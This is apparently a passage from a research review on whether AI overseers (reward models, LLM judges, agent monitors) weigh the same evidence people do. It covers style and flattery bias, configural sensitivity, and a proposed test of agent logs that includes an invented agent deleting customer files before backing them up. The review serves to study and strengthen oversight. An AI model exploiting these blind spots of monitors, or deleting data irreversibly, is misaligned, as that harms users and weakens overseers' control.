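Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to remove texture and warped them to disrupt shape, applying each edit at many strengths. Where the two edits did equal damage by the study's measure, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. They conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

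Neither result is conclusive. Jiang and colleagues used different edits, and their scale depends on the measurements they chose to describe a picture. With different measurements, blurring might score as more damaging than warping.

The difference between preference under conflict and reliance matters for overseers too. Suppose an LLM judge always picks the longer of two answers but checks the facts perfectly when the lengths are equal. It would get everything wrong in a conflict test that pairs short correct answers with long wrong ones, and everything right in a test with answers of equal length. Someone who ran only one of these tests would conclude either that the judge ignores facts or that it ignores length.

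### Style against substance

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, combines both designs. It begins with an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead. One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence that called the thought experiment an illustration of quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence then raised its score to 4.66.

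The benchmark pairs correct and incorrect answers to questions about facts, mathematics and code, and good and bad responses to requests that are dangerous or only sound dangerous. The language model GPT-4o wrote most of these answers and responses, including the incorrect ones, so an overseer cannot do well just by recognising the better writer. GPT-4o also wrote three versions of each answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with formatting such as headings and lists.

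The benchmark pairs each of the three correct versions with each of the three incorrect ones, which gives nine comparisons per question. In the three Normal comparisons, both answers have the same style. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three Easy comparisons, and the incorrect answer has it in the three Hard ones. A reward model that judges only content should do equally well on all three types, while one that uses length or formatting will do well on Easy and badly on Hard, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains.

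| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| A model based on Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork-Reward had the highest average of the nearly 40 models tested in 2024, yet it did worse than chance on Hard comparisons and was right only 28.4% of the time on those in mathematics. Its Normal score shows that it could often tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so its low Hard score reflects style outweighing substance. The model based on Qwen2-7B had the highest Easy score in the table and the lowest Hard score, so a benchmark with only Easy pairs would have ranked it first. SOLAR showed the reverse pattern, doing better when the correct answer was the plainer one.

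These preferences can carry over into chatbots trained with the scores. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the language models trained on them. The language models depended less on style for their own good ratings when their reward models had higher Hard scores, but four cases are too few to establish how strong the relationship is.

RM-Bench has two weaknesses as evidence that overseers rely on style more than people do. First, the short versions of chat answers averaged about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 351 for the correct detailed versions. Answers that short leave out information as well as style, and a reader might reasonably want that information. Second, the benchmark compares reward models with an answer key, not with people choosing between the same pairs, and people might also choose a well-formatted wrong answer, especially in mathematics.

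Average scores on the benchmark have risen since 2024. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.1% for a small LLM judge, compared with 70.1% for Skywork-Reward. The judge lists the differences between two answers and labels each as material or immaterial before it decides. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them. But a model can raise its average through the Easy and Normal comparisons alone, so a higher average does not necessarily mean less reliance on style.

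Other benchmarks remove cues to check that their own scores don't depend on them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can choose the answer that suits a particular user. The reward models' preferences persisted after the answers were paraphrased to remove telltale wording. Simple classifiers were also trained to pick the better answer from style alone, and none exceeded 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Style may therefore still give some information about the right answer, but not enough to explain a high score.

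### Flattery, fluff and fog

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares overseers with people most directly. It tests five cues: length, list structure, jargon, flattery (agreeing with or praising the user) and vagueness (covering many points but none in depth).

For each cue, the team built 100 counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of answers that differ, as far as possible, only in that cue. GPT-4o wrote an answer to a question and then rewrote it to strengthen the cue, for example by adding jargon. It then rewrote the new version to remove the cue. The team compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

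To test length, structure and jargon, the team mostly used everyday questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between chatbots' answers. For flattery, the team generated questions that express an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The questions used to test vagueness were about research on language technology.

Three people judged each pair and could declare a tie. Crowd workers in the United States and Britain judged the pairs for four of the cues. Judging vagueness required expertise, so three of the paper's authors did it, knowing what the study was about. The overseers were four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, and three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

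The paper uses two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the answer with the stronger cue. Miscalibration is the share in which the overseer's choice differs from most people's. Suppose that in ten pairs, people prefer the longer answer only in the first three and a reward model prefers it only in the next three. Both have a skew of 30%, but they disagree on six pairs, so miscalibration is 60%.

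The reward models preferred longer, vaguer and more jargon-heavy answers more often than people did. They chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, well above the human rate. They preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs, but so did people, and they chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did. LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness, and they chose the flattering answer in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

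Averaged over the five cues, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. That number is hard to interpret alone because miscalibration, unlike error consistency, has no correction for chance. If people prefer the altered answer at a rate *h* and an overseer does so at a rate *m*, and their choices are otherwise unrelated, they should disagree on this share of pairs:

expected disagreement = *m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)

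| Cue strengthened | People preferred it | Reward models preferred it | Expected disagreement | Actual disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | about 90% | 89.5% | 19% | 12.6% |
| Flattery | about 50% | slightly less often | 50% | 40.6% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 49% | over 50% |

The reward models and people disagreed little about lists, mostly because both nearly always chose the list. The reward models chose the flattering answer as often as people did overall, but often in different pairs. For jargon, knowing which answer people preferred would not have helped predict the reward models' choice.

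The human votes were noisy too. Of the 89 length pairs left after the team removed those without a majority, the published agreement rate implies that the three voters were unanimous on 14, or 16%. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, although some of the split votes may include a tie. Much of the disagreement about particular pairs may therefore come from noise in the human votes. The difference in overall rates is more reliable, because random voting would pull the human rate towards 50%, not down to 34%.

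The edits also changed several cues at once, as style transfer did. In one of the paper's examples, the original answer is that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, mentions the stress hormone cortisol and uses more technical language. A preference for the longer version could therefore reflect its length, detail or jargon.

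Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that the reward models exaggerate patterns in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained any. In the counterfactual pairs, people chose the answer with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon may go along with expertise or detail that people value, and a reward model can learn to reward the jargon itself. Counterfactual pairs reveal the difference, which is also why the team tried them as extra training data.

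### Weighing several cues at once

Counterfactual pairs test one cue at a time, but ordinary answers differ in many ways at once. Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty in studying the judgement of doctors, managers and other experts, and one method they use is policy capturing. They record the cues in many cases, along with a person's verdicts, and calculate how much weight on each cue would best reproduce those verdicts. The method builds on psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a judge perceives the world only through imperfect cues. Fitting the same equation to a person's verdicts and to an overseer's shows which cues each weighs more heavily than the other does.

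Here is an invented example with two cues. For each pair of answers, *E* is the number of factual errors in the second answer minus the number in the first, and *L* is how much longer the first answer is, in hundreds of words. The chance that a judge prefers the first answer is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b*₁ × *E* + *b*₂ × *L*

The weights *b*₁ and *b*₂ come from the judge's past verdicts. When *z* is 0, the judge is equally likely to pick either answer, and the larger *z* is, the more likely it is to pick the first. Suppose the first answer has one fewer error but is 200 words shorter, so *E* = 1 and *L* = −2.

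| Invented judge | Weight on errors (*b*₁) | Weight on length (*b*₂) | Extra words that offset one error | Chance of preferring the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive person | 1.6 | 0.2 | 800 | 77% |
| Distracted person | 0.8 | 0.1 | 800 | 65% |
| Overseer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100 | 31% |

The distracted person and the overseer give errors the same weight, but only the overseer's values differ from the attentive person's. Random slips shrink all of a judge's weights by the same factor, so the raw weights reflect both what a judge values and how consistent it is. The slips don't change the ratio between weights, so the ratio shows what each judge values. Both people would accept one more error in exchange for 800 extra words, while the overseer would accept it for 100.

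The method works only if the cues vary separately. If the longer answer in every pair also had fewer errors, many combinations of weights would fit equally well. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing or editing pairs so that length and errors are unrelated, as RM-Bench does with style and correctness.

The equation also assumes that judges add up cues, which may be false. A person might reject any answer with a serious error and consider length only when both answers are correct. The calculation would still produce a weight for length, even though no number of extra words would make this person accept the error.

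A cue missing from the list is harder to deal with. Suppose an overseer responds to a confident tone but not to length, and longer answers usually sound more confident. If the experimenter records only errors and length, the calculation will attribute the effect of tone to length. The overseer would seem to reward padding, even though padding an answer without changing its tone would have no effect.

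### Finding cues that nobody listed

Some newer methods search for cues instead of starting with a list of them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven datasets in which people chose between two answers. They first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's.

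A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input with a few active features, then learned 32 recurring kinds of difference between answers. About four features were active in a typical pair. For each one, a language model described what distinguished the answers in five pairs where the feature was strong, for example "uses emojis". The team kept a description only if another language model could predict from it alone, to some extent, which answers had the feature in other pairs.

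Finally, they calculated each feature's effect on people's votes while holding the difference in length constant. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, formatting such as headings and lists raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing the user's request lowered it by 31 points. In another dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points.

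How much weight people gave a cue also depended on who was voting. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection for training helpful and harmless chatbots, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points. LMArena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Voters on Reddit liked jokes and informal language, while those in two other collections did not. An overseer could therefore put more weight on a cue than one group does and less than another does.

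The features captured much, but not all, of what determined the votes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.672 on average at predicting people's choices, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same votes. They therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. In one collection, where people had explained their choices, at least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

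Movva and colleagues designed the method to explain human votes, but it works equally well on an overseer's verdicts. If a person and an overseer judged the same pairs, an experimenter could compare their weights on each of the 32 features.

Other methods look for cues in the preference data or inside the reward model. Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress a set of preferences into a short list of written principles, which may reveal biases in the votes. For *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), researchers ran a reward model on RM-Bench, collected the passages that activated each internal feature and had GPT-4o describe what the passages had in common. One feature responded to calculations, programming and mathematical reasoning, and another to ethical themes such as privacy. The researchers then sorted the features by whether they aligned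 or conflicted with human preferences.

Automatic discovery also misses some things. Movva and colleagues left out mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is right. Their features might therefore not show when an overseer overlooks a wrong figure. They would also miss cues outside the answers, such as a label naming each answer's author.

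A discovered feature may also only accompany the cue that sways the judge, as length accompanied tone in the invented example. For example, the 19-point advantage for formatting on LMArena could come partly from better-organised content. To test this, an experimenter would have to remove the headings and lists from the same answers, keep the content in the same order, and have both people and overseers judge them again.

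## Does an overseer notice when the parts are right but the whole makes no sense?

An experimenter can isolate the effect of length, jargon or formatting by adding it to an answer or taking it away. Faults in configuration, the way the parts are arranged into a whole, are harder to isolate because they do not lie in any one part. For example, every step of a solution may be true while the steps come in an order that proves nothing, or a flawless solution may answer a different question from the one the user asked.

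For years, image-recognition networks were largely insensitive to how parts are arranged. The best recent ones are nearly as sensitive to it as people are. There is much less evidence about overseers that judge text, and the most direct study of reward models can be interpreted in more than one way.

### Networks that go by the parts

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested two standard networks of the time, AlexNet and VGG-19, on silhouettes of objects. They made two edited versions of silhouettes that the networks had labelled correctly. In one, they cut the silhouette apart and rearranged the pieces, which kept most of the local outline, such as the curve of an ear, but destroyed the overall shape. In the other, they kept the overall shape but gave its edge small saw teeth.

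People and the networks could both name the original silhouettes, but they relied on different evidence. When the silhouettes were rearranged, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. People had no difficulty with the saw teeth, but the networks could no longer classify the objects.

*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, 2023) describes an even simpler example from later work by the same group. The researchers trained networks to tell squares from circles, then drew squares out of small curves and circles out of small corners. The networks consistently labelled the squares as circles and the circles as squares.

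A network can label a surprising share of ordinary photographs correctly from small parts alone. BagNets are networks designed to use only small windows of the picture, so they cannot relate one part of an object to a distant part. The most restricted version, with windows at most 9 pixels wide in pictures 224 pixels wide, picks the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels for 41% of photographs, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025). With windows of up to 33 pixels, about 2% of the picture's area, accuracy rises to 61%.

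This is probably because the parts of objects in photographs are nearly always arranged correctly. A picture with a dog's nose, fur and paws almost always shows a dog, so a network loses little by ignoring where they are. It can use the parts as a shortcut, as the judge that counts words uses length.

### Animals cut in half

Rearranging a silhouette also creates new edges where the pieces meet, which could confuse a person or a network for reasons unrelated to the overall shape. In 2022 the psychologists Nicholas Baker and James Elder published an experiment with a cleaner edit. They cut animal silhouettes horizontally through the middle, flipped the top half from left to right, and rejoined the halves into a single object. A horse's head, for example, would end up above its hind legs. They called these "Frankenstein" silhouettes. For comparison, they made versions with the halves misaligned,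 which left a visible cut.

The visible cut lowered the accuracy of both people and networks, as Jarvers and Neumann (2023) explain in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks*. The Frankenstein silhouettes lowered people's accuracy, but the networks did as well on them as on the intact animals.

How much accuracy people lost depended heavily on the animal. Samet (2025), in *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials*, used Frankenstein silhouettes to study brain responses and sorted the silhouettes by how much they had reduced people's accuracy in a test with nine possible answers. In the strongly affected group, accuracy was 23–50% lower than for the intact animals, with an average drop of 33.9%. In the weakly affected group, the average drop was 1.4%. One reason may be symmetry. As Doshi and colleagues point out, flipping half of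 a symmetrical shape changes nothing. A network that keeps its accuracy on the weakly affected animals is doing what people do, so evidence of a difference between the network and people comes from the strongly affected animals.

Baker and Elder also turned the silhouettes upside down, which made the animals harder for both people and networks to recognise. People's accuracy fell less for Frankenstein animals than for intact ones, which suggests that turning an intact animal upside down hurts recognition partly because people can no longer use its overall arrangement as well. The networks' accuracy fell by the same amount for both kinds of animal.

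Several changes to the networks failed to help. CORnet, the brain-inspired design mentioned earlier, has recurrent connections that feed its signals back into its own processing, as the brain's do. Another network had learned to favour shape by training on pictures with altered textures. Vision transformers can combine information from across the whole picture. All of them did as well on the Frankenstein animals as on intact ones. A network can therefore prefer shape to texture and still use only local pieces of shape.

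In York University's announcement of the study (2022), Elder warned that the failure could be dangerous in real applications. Jarvers and Neumann are more cautious about what silhouettes can prove, because the networks had learned from photographs and networks often do badly on unfamiliar kinds of picture. A network might use both local and overall shape in photographs but be able to apply only the local part to silhouettes.

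The researchers degraded local or overall shape in photographs and silhouettes and examined the networks' internal activations. The simplest networks could not combine shape information across the whole object. Networks with recurrent connections, or with residual connections that let signals skip layers, responded weakly to overall shape in their middle layers, but this information did not reach the final decision. Similarly, an overseer's activations might distinguish a coherent argument from a jumbled one even if its verdict does not.

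Networks' trouble with shape may be one case of a wider difficulty with relations between things. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues trained networks on pictures of two polygons, one containing a dot, to decide whether the polygon with the dot had more sides. The networks learned to do this for polygons with three to five sides, but did no better than chance on polygons with six to ten. People learned the rule from relatively few examples and applied it to the new polygons without difficulty. The networks were AlexNet and ResNet-50, both already old designs at the time.

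Older designs did respond to some kinds of arrangement. All faces have the same parts, so the spacing of the eyes, nose and mouth helps to tell one person from another. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that networks trained to recognise faces respond to that spacing. This is plausibly because networks learn to use configuration when they can't do their training task well without it.

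### Two objects from the same sixteen pieces

Doshi and colleagues built a test that a network can't pass by recognising parts. Each item is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, say, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other.

The pictures come from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a description. To make an anagram, the generator estimates at each step what noise to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf. It then rearranges the pieces and estimates what to remove to make the result look more like an elephant. It puts the second estimate back into the original arrangement and combines it with the first. After many steps, the same pieces look like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

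A network has to name the object in each picture from nine categories. Its Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which it names both correctly:

score = pairs with both pictures right / all pairs

Random guessing would get both right in 1 of 81 pairs, or 1.2%. A network that ignored arrangement completely would never get both right, because it would give the wolf and the elephant the same label when they have the same pieces. If the team had counted pictures instead of pairs, the same network could have scored 50% by naming one of the two objects in each pair.

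The team tested 86 trained networks. The table shows five of them.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | 41.4% | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on category labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |

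The BagNets are a control for the possibility that a network might recognise the object from only the new patterns that appear along the seams when the pieces change places. The BagNets' windows can straddle a seam, so they could have used these patterns if that worked, but they scored close to chance.

The most informative comparison is between ViT-B/16 and SigLIP. Both are vision transformers of the same type and size, with almost equal accuracy on photographs. Yet one recognised both objects more than three times as often as the other, a difference that ImageNet accuracy would not have predicted. Since the two share a basic design, the difference probably comes from their training data and methods. This may also explain why switching to transformers did not help in Baker and Elder's experiment.

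The published scores are all close to multiples of 1/72, so the test probably has 72 pairs, one for each ordered combination of two different categories. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points in either direction. The 54-point gap between ViT-B/16 and SigLIP is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences among the best networks may be.

The best networks scored almost as well as the people who took the same test, so image networks are no longer all insensitive to how parts are arranged. A network released today may still have this problem, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to whether it does.

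A network's preference for shape over texture is also a poor guide to whether it notices how parts fit together. Three methods of increasing this shape bias, including training on altered textures, had little or no effect on networks' Configural Shape Score. Across the 86 networks, shape bias and the score had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

The Configural Shape Score predicted some other useful abilities better than shape bias did. Its correlation with accuracy on noisy pictures was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. Its correlation with relying on the object instead of the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. These correlations don't prove that sensitivity to configuration causes the other abilities, since better training could improve all of them.

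### What carries the ability

A transformer divides a picture into small tiles and describes each one with a list of numbers. In each layer, a process called attention updates each tile's description using information from other tiles. Doshi and colleagues could therefore find out where sensitivity to configuration comes from by blocking attention between chosen tiles and measuring how the score changed.

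The researchers tried this on DINOv2, which divides each picture into a 16-by-16 grid of tiles. One of the 16 puzzle pieces is between four and five tiles wide. In the first test, each tile could draw only on tiles one or two steps away, which kept it mostly within its own piece. In the second, it could draw only on tiles farther away. They applied each restriction to one processing stage at a time.

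Limiting the middle layers to nearby tiles sharply reduced the Configural Shape Score, while limiting them to distant tiles made little or no difference. In both conditions, the part of the network that gathers information for the final decision could still draw on every tile, so the score fell because the tiles could not exchange information over long distances. The low-scoring ViT-B/16 depended less on these long-range connections.

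This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the mechanism and observed the effect, though only in two networks.

In a second analysis, which also covered other designs, the team compared the networks' internal descriptions of three kinds of picture pair: a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces, a wolf and an elephant made from different pieces, and two wolves made from different pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a network that scored 77.8%, pictures made from the same pieces had the most similar descriptions. By the last layers, the two wolves had the most similar descriptions, and sharing pieces no longer mattered. In ResNet-50, which scored 16.7%, pictures made from the same pieces had the most similar descriptions throughout.

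### A solution without its question

In 2021, several groups ran similar tests on text by shuffling the words in test sentences. Language models of that generation, such as BERT, often gave the same answer even when the new order made little sense to a person. Like the parts of a photograph, the words alone were often enough to get the answer right. Those models were tiny by today's standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

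For an overseer, the most important relation is often the one between a question and its answer. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested whether reward models for mathematics use it. These reward models estimate the chance that a solution is correct, given the question:

score ≈ *P*(solution is correct | question)

Whether an answer is correct depends on the question, so 30 may be right for one question and wrong for another. The team collected 32 solutions to each question from a language model and scored them with a reward model. They then altered the reward model's input and measured how much each score changed.

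Deleting the question generally changed the reward model's scores least. Deleting the second half of the solution often changed them more than deleting the first half, and deleting everything except the final answer changed them most. Deleting the question also changed the model's ranking of solutions to the same question less than the other edits did.

To measure the practical effect, the team then had a language model write 4, 8 or 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. The table gives the share of picked solutions that were correct, averaged over four sets of problems. Without a reward model, the language model was right 64.4% of the time.

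| What the reward model received | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| Full solution only | 65.3% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Question and second half of solution | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.5% |

When choosing among 16 solutions, the reward model was almost as useful without the question as with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem.

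The figures support that conclusion only modestly. When choosing from 16 solutions with all the information, the reward model raised accuracy by only 2.1 points, so no deletion could have lowered accuracy by much more than that. Without the question, the gain was still 1.7 points. When the model chose from four solutions, removing the question cut the gain from 1.8 points to 0.9. Differences this small may also be due to chance. On MATH500, the model's picks from 16 solutions were more accurate without the question by 0.6 points, or three of the 500 problems.

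A judge can also often guess the question from the solution. If the solution says "Ana reads 12 pages a day for 5 days, so she reads 12 × 5 = 60 pages," the judge can check the multiplication without seeing the question. But the judge couldn't tell from the solution alone if the question gave 21 pages a day, or asked how many pages Ana had left. If most of the language model's mistakes were slips in the working, and few came from misreading the question, even a perfect judge would lose little accuracy without the question.

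### A solution with the wrong question

Deleting the question tests whether a reward model needs it, while replacing it with one that doesn't fit the solution tests whether the model responds to a mismatch. The second test is closer to the one with the Frankenstein animals. Xu and colleagues created mismatches both by pairing solutions with other questions from the same collection and by replacing the numbers in the right question with random ones.

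Both changes affected the scores more than deleting the question did. Changing the numbers had the largest effect, especially on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. So when a question was present, the reward model that Xu and colleagues used for this test gave scores that depended on whether the question's numbers matched those in the solution.

Xu and colleagues count this sensitivity as further evidence that reward models check consistency instead of understanding the problem. But a careful person would also change their verdict when the question changes. If the question now says that Ana reads 21 pages a day, a solution that uses 12 is wrong, and its score should fall. The large effect on GSM8K may simply reflect how easy those problems are. In the selection test, the language model solved 95.7% of them unaided, so most solutions to them started with high scores that could fall.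 A solution that was already wrong should keep its low score however the question is changed.

More worryingly, swapping the question for an unrelated one moved the scores only moderately. A solution about reading doesn't answer a question about trains, so a correct solution's score should fall as much when the question is swapped as when the numbers are changed. The reward model may have compared numbers more than meanings, and treated an unrelated question a little like a missing one. The measurements can't confirm this, because they record how far each score moved but not in which direction, and they mix correct solutions with incorrect ones.

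Xu and colleagues did not give people the same task. People could probably also mark many solutions without the question, by working out what it was, as in the example about Ana. They would be much less likely to accept a solution to an unrelated question. If so, people and reward models would differ little when the question is deleted, but might differ a lot when it is swapped for another.

The reward models were also small, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the result may not hold for the much larger language models now used as judges. Image networks went from failing this kind of test to nearly matching people within a few years, and larger judges may have improved in the same way.

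### What an equivalent test of overseers could look like

The anagram test works because the same parts appear in both pictures and a network gets credit only if it gets both right. A test for text could follow the same two rules. The examples below are illustrations, not published tests.

Suppose two questions both start with Sam owning 10 stamps. In the first, he buys 5 more and then doubles his collection. In the second, he doubles his collection and then buys 5 more. The solution to the first is "10 + 5 = 15, and 15 × 2 = 30", and the solution to the second is "10 × 2 = 20, and 20 + 5 = 25". The arithmetic in both solutions is correct, but each would be wrong as an answer to the other question.

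| | 10 + 5 = 15, 15 × 2 = 30 | 10 × 2 = 20, 20 + 5 = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 5, then doubles | Correct | Incorrect |
| Doubles, then buys 5 | Incorrect | Correct |

An overseer gets credit only if it judges all four combinations of question and solution correctly. One that ignores the question will give each solution the same verdict twice, so it never gets credit. Comparing numbers doesn't help, because both questions contain the same ones. An overseer that guesses at random has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. This design removes the main ambiguity in the results of Xu and colleagues, because an overseer can no longer tell from the solution alone whether it fits its question.

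A monitor of AI agents needs a test of order within a single record. Suppose an agent has the task of tidying a server, and its log contains these three actions:

- Copied the customer files to the backup drive.
- Confirmed that the backup opens.
- Deleted the customer files from the server.

In this order, the log describes careful work. If the deletion comes first, the agent destroyed the files before copying them, and the later lines are either false as written or about something else. If the deletion comes second, the agent took a serious risk, even if the backup turned out to work. Every version contains the same sentences, so a monitor that flags any log containing the word "deleted" will treat them all alike.

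Suppose the test has 100 pairs of logs, each with one safe order and one harmful order. The table shows how four invented monitors would score.

| Invented monitor | Average accuracy on single logs | Pairs with both logs right |
|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | 50% | 0 |
| Flags every log with a deletion | 50% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each log | 50% | about 25 |
| Detects harmful order in 60 pairs, allows everything else | 80% | 60 |

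The first three have the same accuracy on single logs, but the score for pairs separates the coin-tosser from the two that ignore order. Coin-tossing sets the result to beat at 25 out of 100 rather than zero. This is much higher than in the anagram test because a monitor has only two possible verdicts.

Such a test would need to avoid the textual equivalent of patterns along the seams. A shuffled argument often begins with "therefore" or refers to "this result" before giving one, and an overseer could notice this without following the argument. Each step should make sense by itself, without linking words. The experimenter could also run an overseer that receives only two neighbouring lines at a time, as a BagNet receives only small windows of an image. The test pairs are too easy if this overseer does well.

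That limited overseer would do well on the three-line log, because the deletion and the copying can be next to each other. Putting harmless actions between them, such as renaming a folder or checking free disk space, would solve this. Some logs should also have two of these harmless actions swapped. People wouldn't change their verdict on those logs, and a monitor that did would be reacting to an unusual order instead of a harmful one.

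People would have to judge the same logs, with the same instructions and enough time to read them. We can't assume they would succeed, since a tired reader may well miss a deletion that comes forty lines too early. An experimenter could vary the number of lines between the two decisive actions to find the distance at which people, and each monitor, begin to fail.

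## Where does the deciding evidence lie, and how little of it is enough?

The designer of a test log knows which lines decide the verdict because the designer put them there. In an ordinary answer or photograph, an experimenter has to find the deciding evidence. One way is to have people mark the parts they need, estimate which parts most affect a network's output, and compare the two. The other is to cut the input down to the smallest part that still produces the verdict.

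With both approaches, researchers have found that some image networks get the right answer from parts of a picture that people wouldn't choose, and sometimes from fragments that people can't recognise. One team has compared reward models' attention with people's eye movements, but attention is weak evidence of what determines the score a model gives.

### Maps of what people need

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave people a blurred photograph, a question about it and the correct answer. Participants sharpened only as much of the picture as someone else would need to answer the question. A second group answered 78.7% of questions correctly from the partly sharpened pictures, compared with 80.0% from the originals, so the sharpened regions held nearly all the evidence people needed.

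The team compared these human maps with maps from networks that answer questions about pictures. Such a network gives each region a weight, called attention, which controls how much that region contributes to later processing. The team divided each picture into a 14-by-14 grid, ranked the cells by importance in both maps and calculated the correlation between the ranks. If there are *n* cells without ties, and *d* is the difference between a cell's two ranks, the correlation is:

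ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The same calculation works for the parts of a written answer. In this invented example, a person and an overseer rank five parts by their importance to the verdict.

| Part of the answer | Person's rank | Overseer's rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit of measurement | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Conclusion | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Heading | 4 | 1 | 9 |
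| Greeting | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squares add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. It is positive even though the overseer relies mainly on the heading, partly because both rankings put the greeting last. The correlation gives agreement at the bottom of the rankings the same weight as agreement at the top.

In the experiment by Das and colleagues, the most accurate network's maps correlated at 0.26 with human maps, compared with 0.62 between two people. A model that predicts where people look when they have no task reached 0.50, even though it never received the question. It did well mostly because the important objects in photographs tend to be near the middle. When the team kept only the human maps that did not favour the middle, this model's correlation fell to −0.06 and the most accurate network's to 0.11.

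### More accurate, less like people

In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) used an online game called ClickMe to collect human maps on a much larger scale. A player sees a photograph with its label and paints over the parts that matter most for recognising the object. A network receives only the painted parts, and the player earns more points the sooner it recognises the object. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs.

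The ClickMe players' maps correlated strongly with maps from an earlier game in which a second person did the guessing. This suggests that players marked what they would use themselves, rather than learning to paint whatever helps the network. In a separate test, people had about half a second to decide whether a picture contained an animal. They reached their best performance once they could see 6% of its pixels, chosen from the most important parts of the ClickMe maps.

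Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the ClickMe maps with maps from 84 networks. They calculated a network's map from the gradient, which measures how much the score for a label would change if one pixel changed very slightly:

importance of pixel *i* = ∂(score for the label) / ∂(pixel *i*)

The team split the players into two random groups, and the groups' average maps correlated at 0.66. They then divided each network's correlation with people by this number, so a score of 100% would mean the network matched people as well as the two groups matched each other.

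The highest agreement with people was only 38%, for DenseNet121. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, reached 22% agreement. That was no better than the BagNet with 33-pixel windows, which can't relate distant parts of an object and labelled only 63% of photographs correctly. People tended to choose animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while networks gave more weight to the surroundings.

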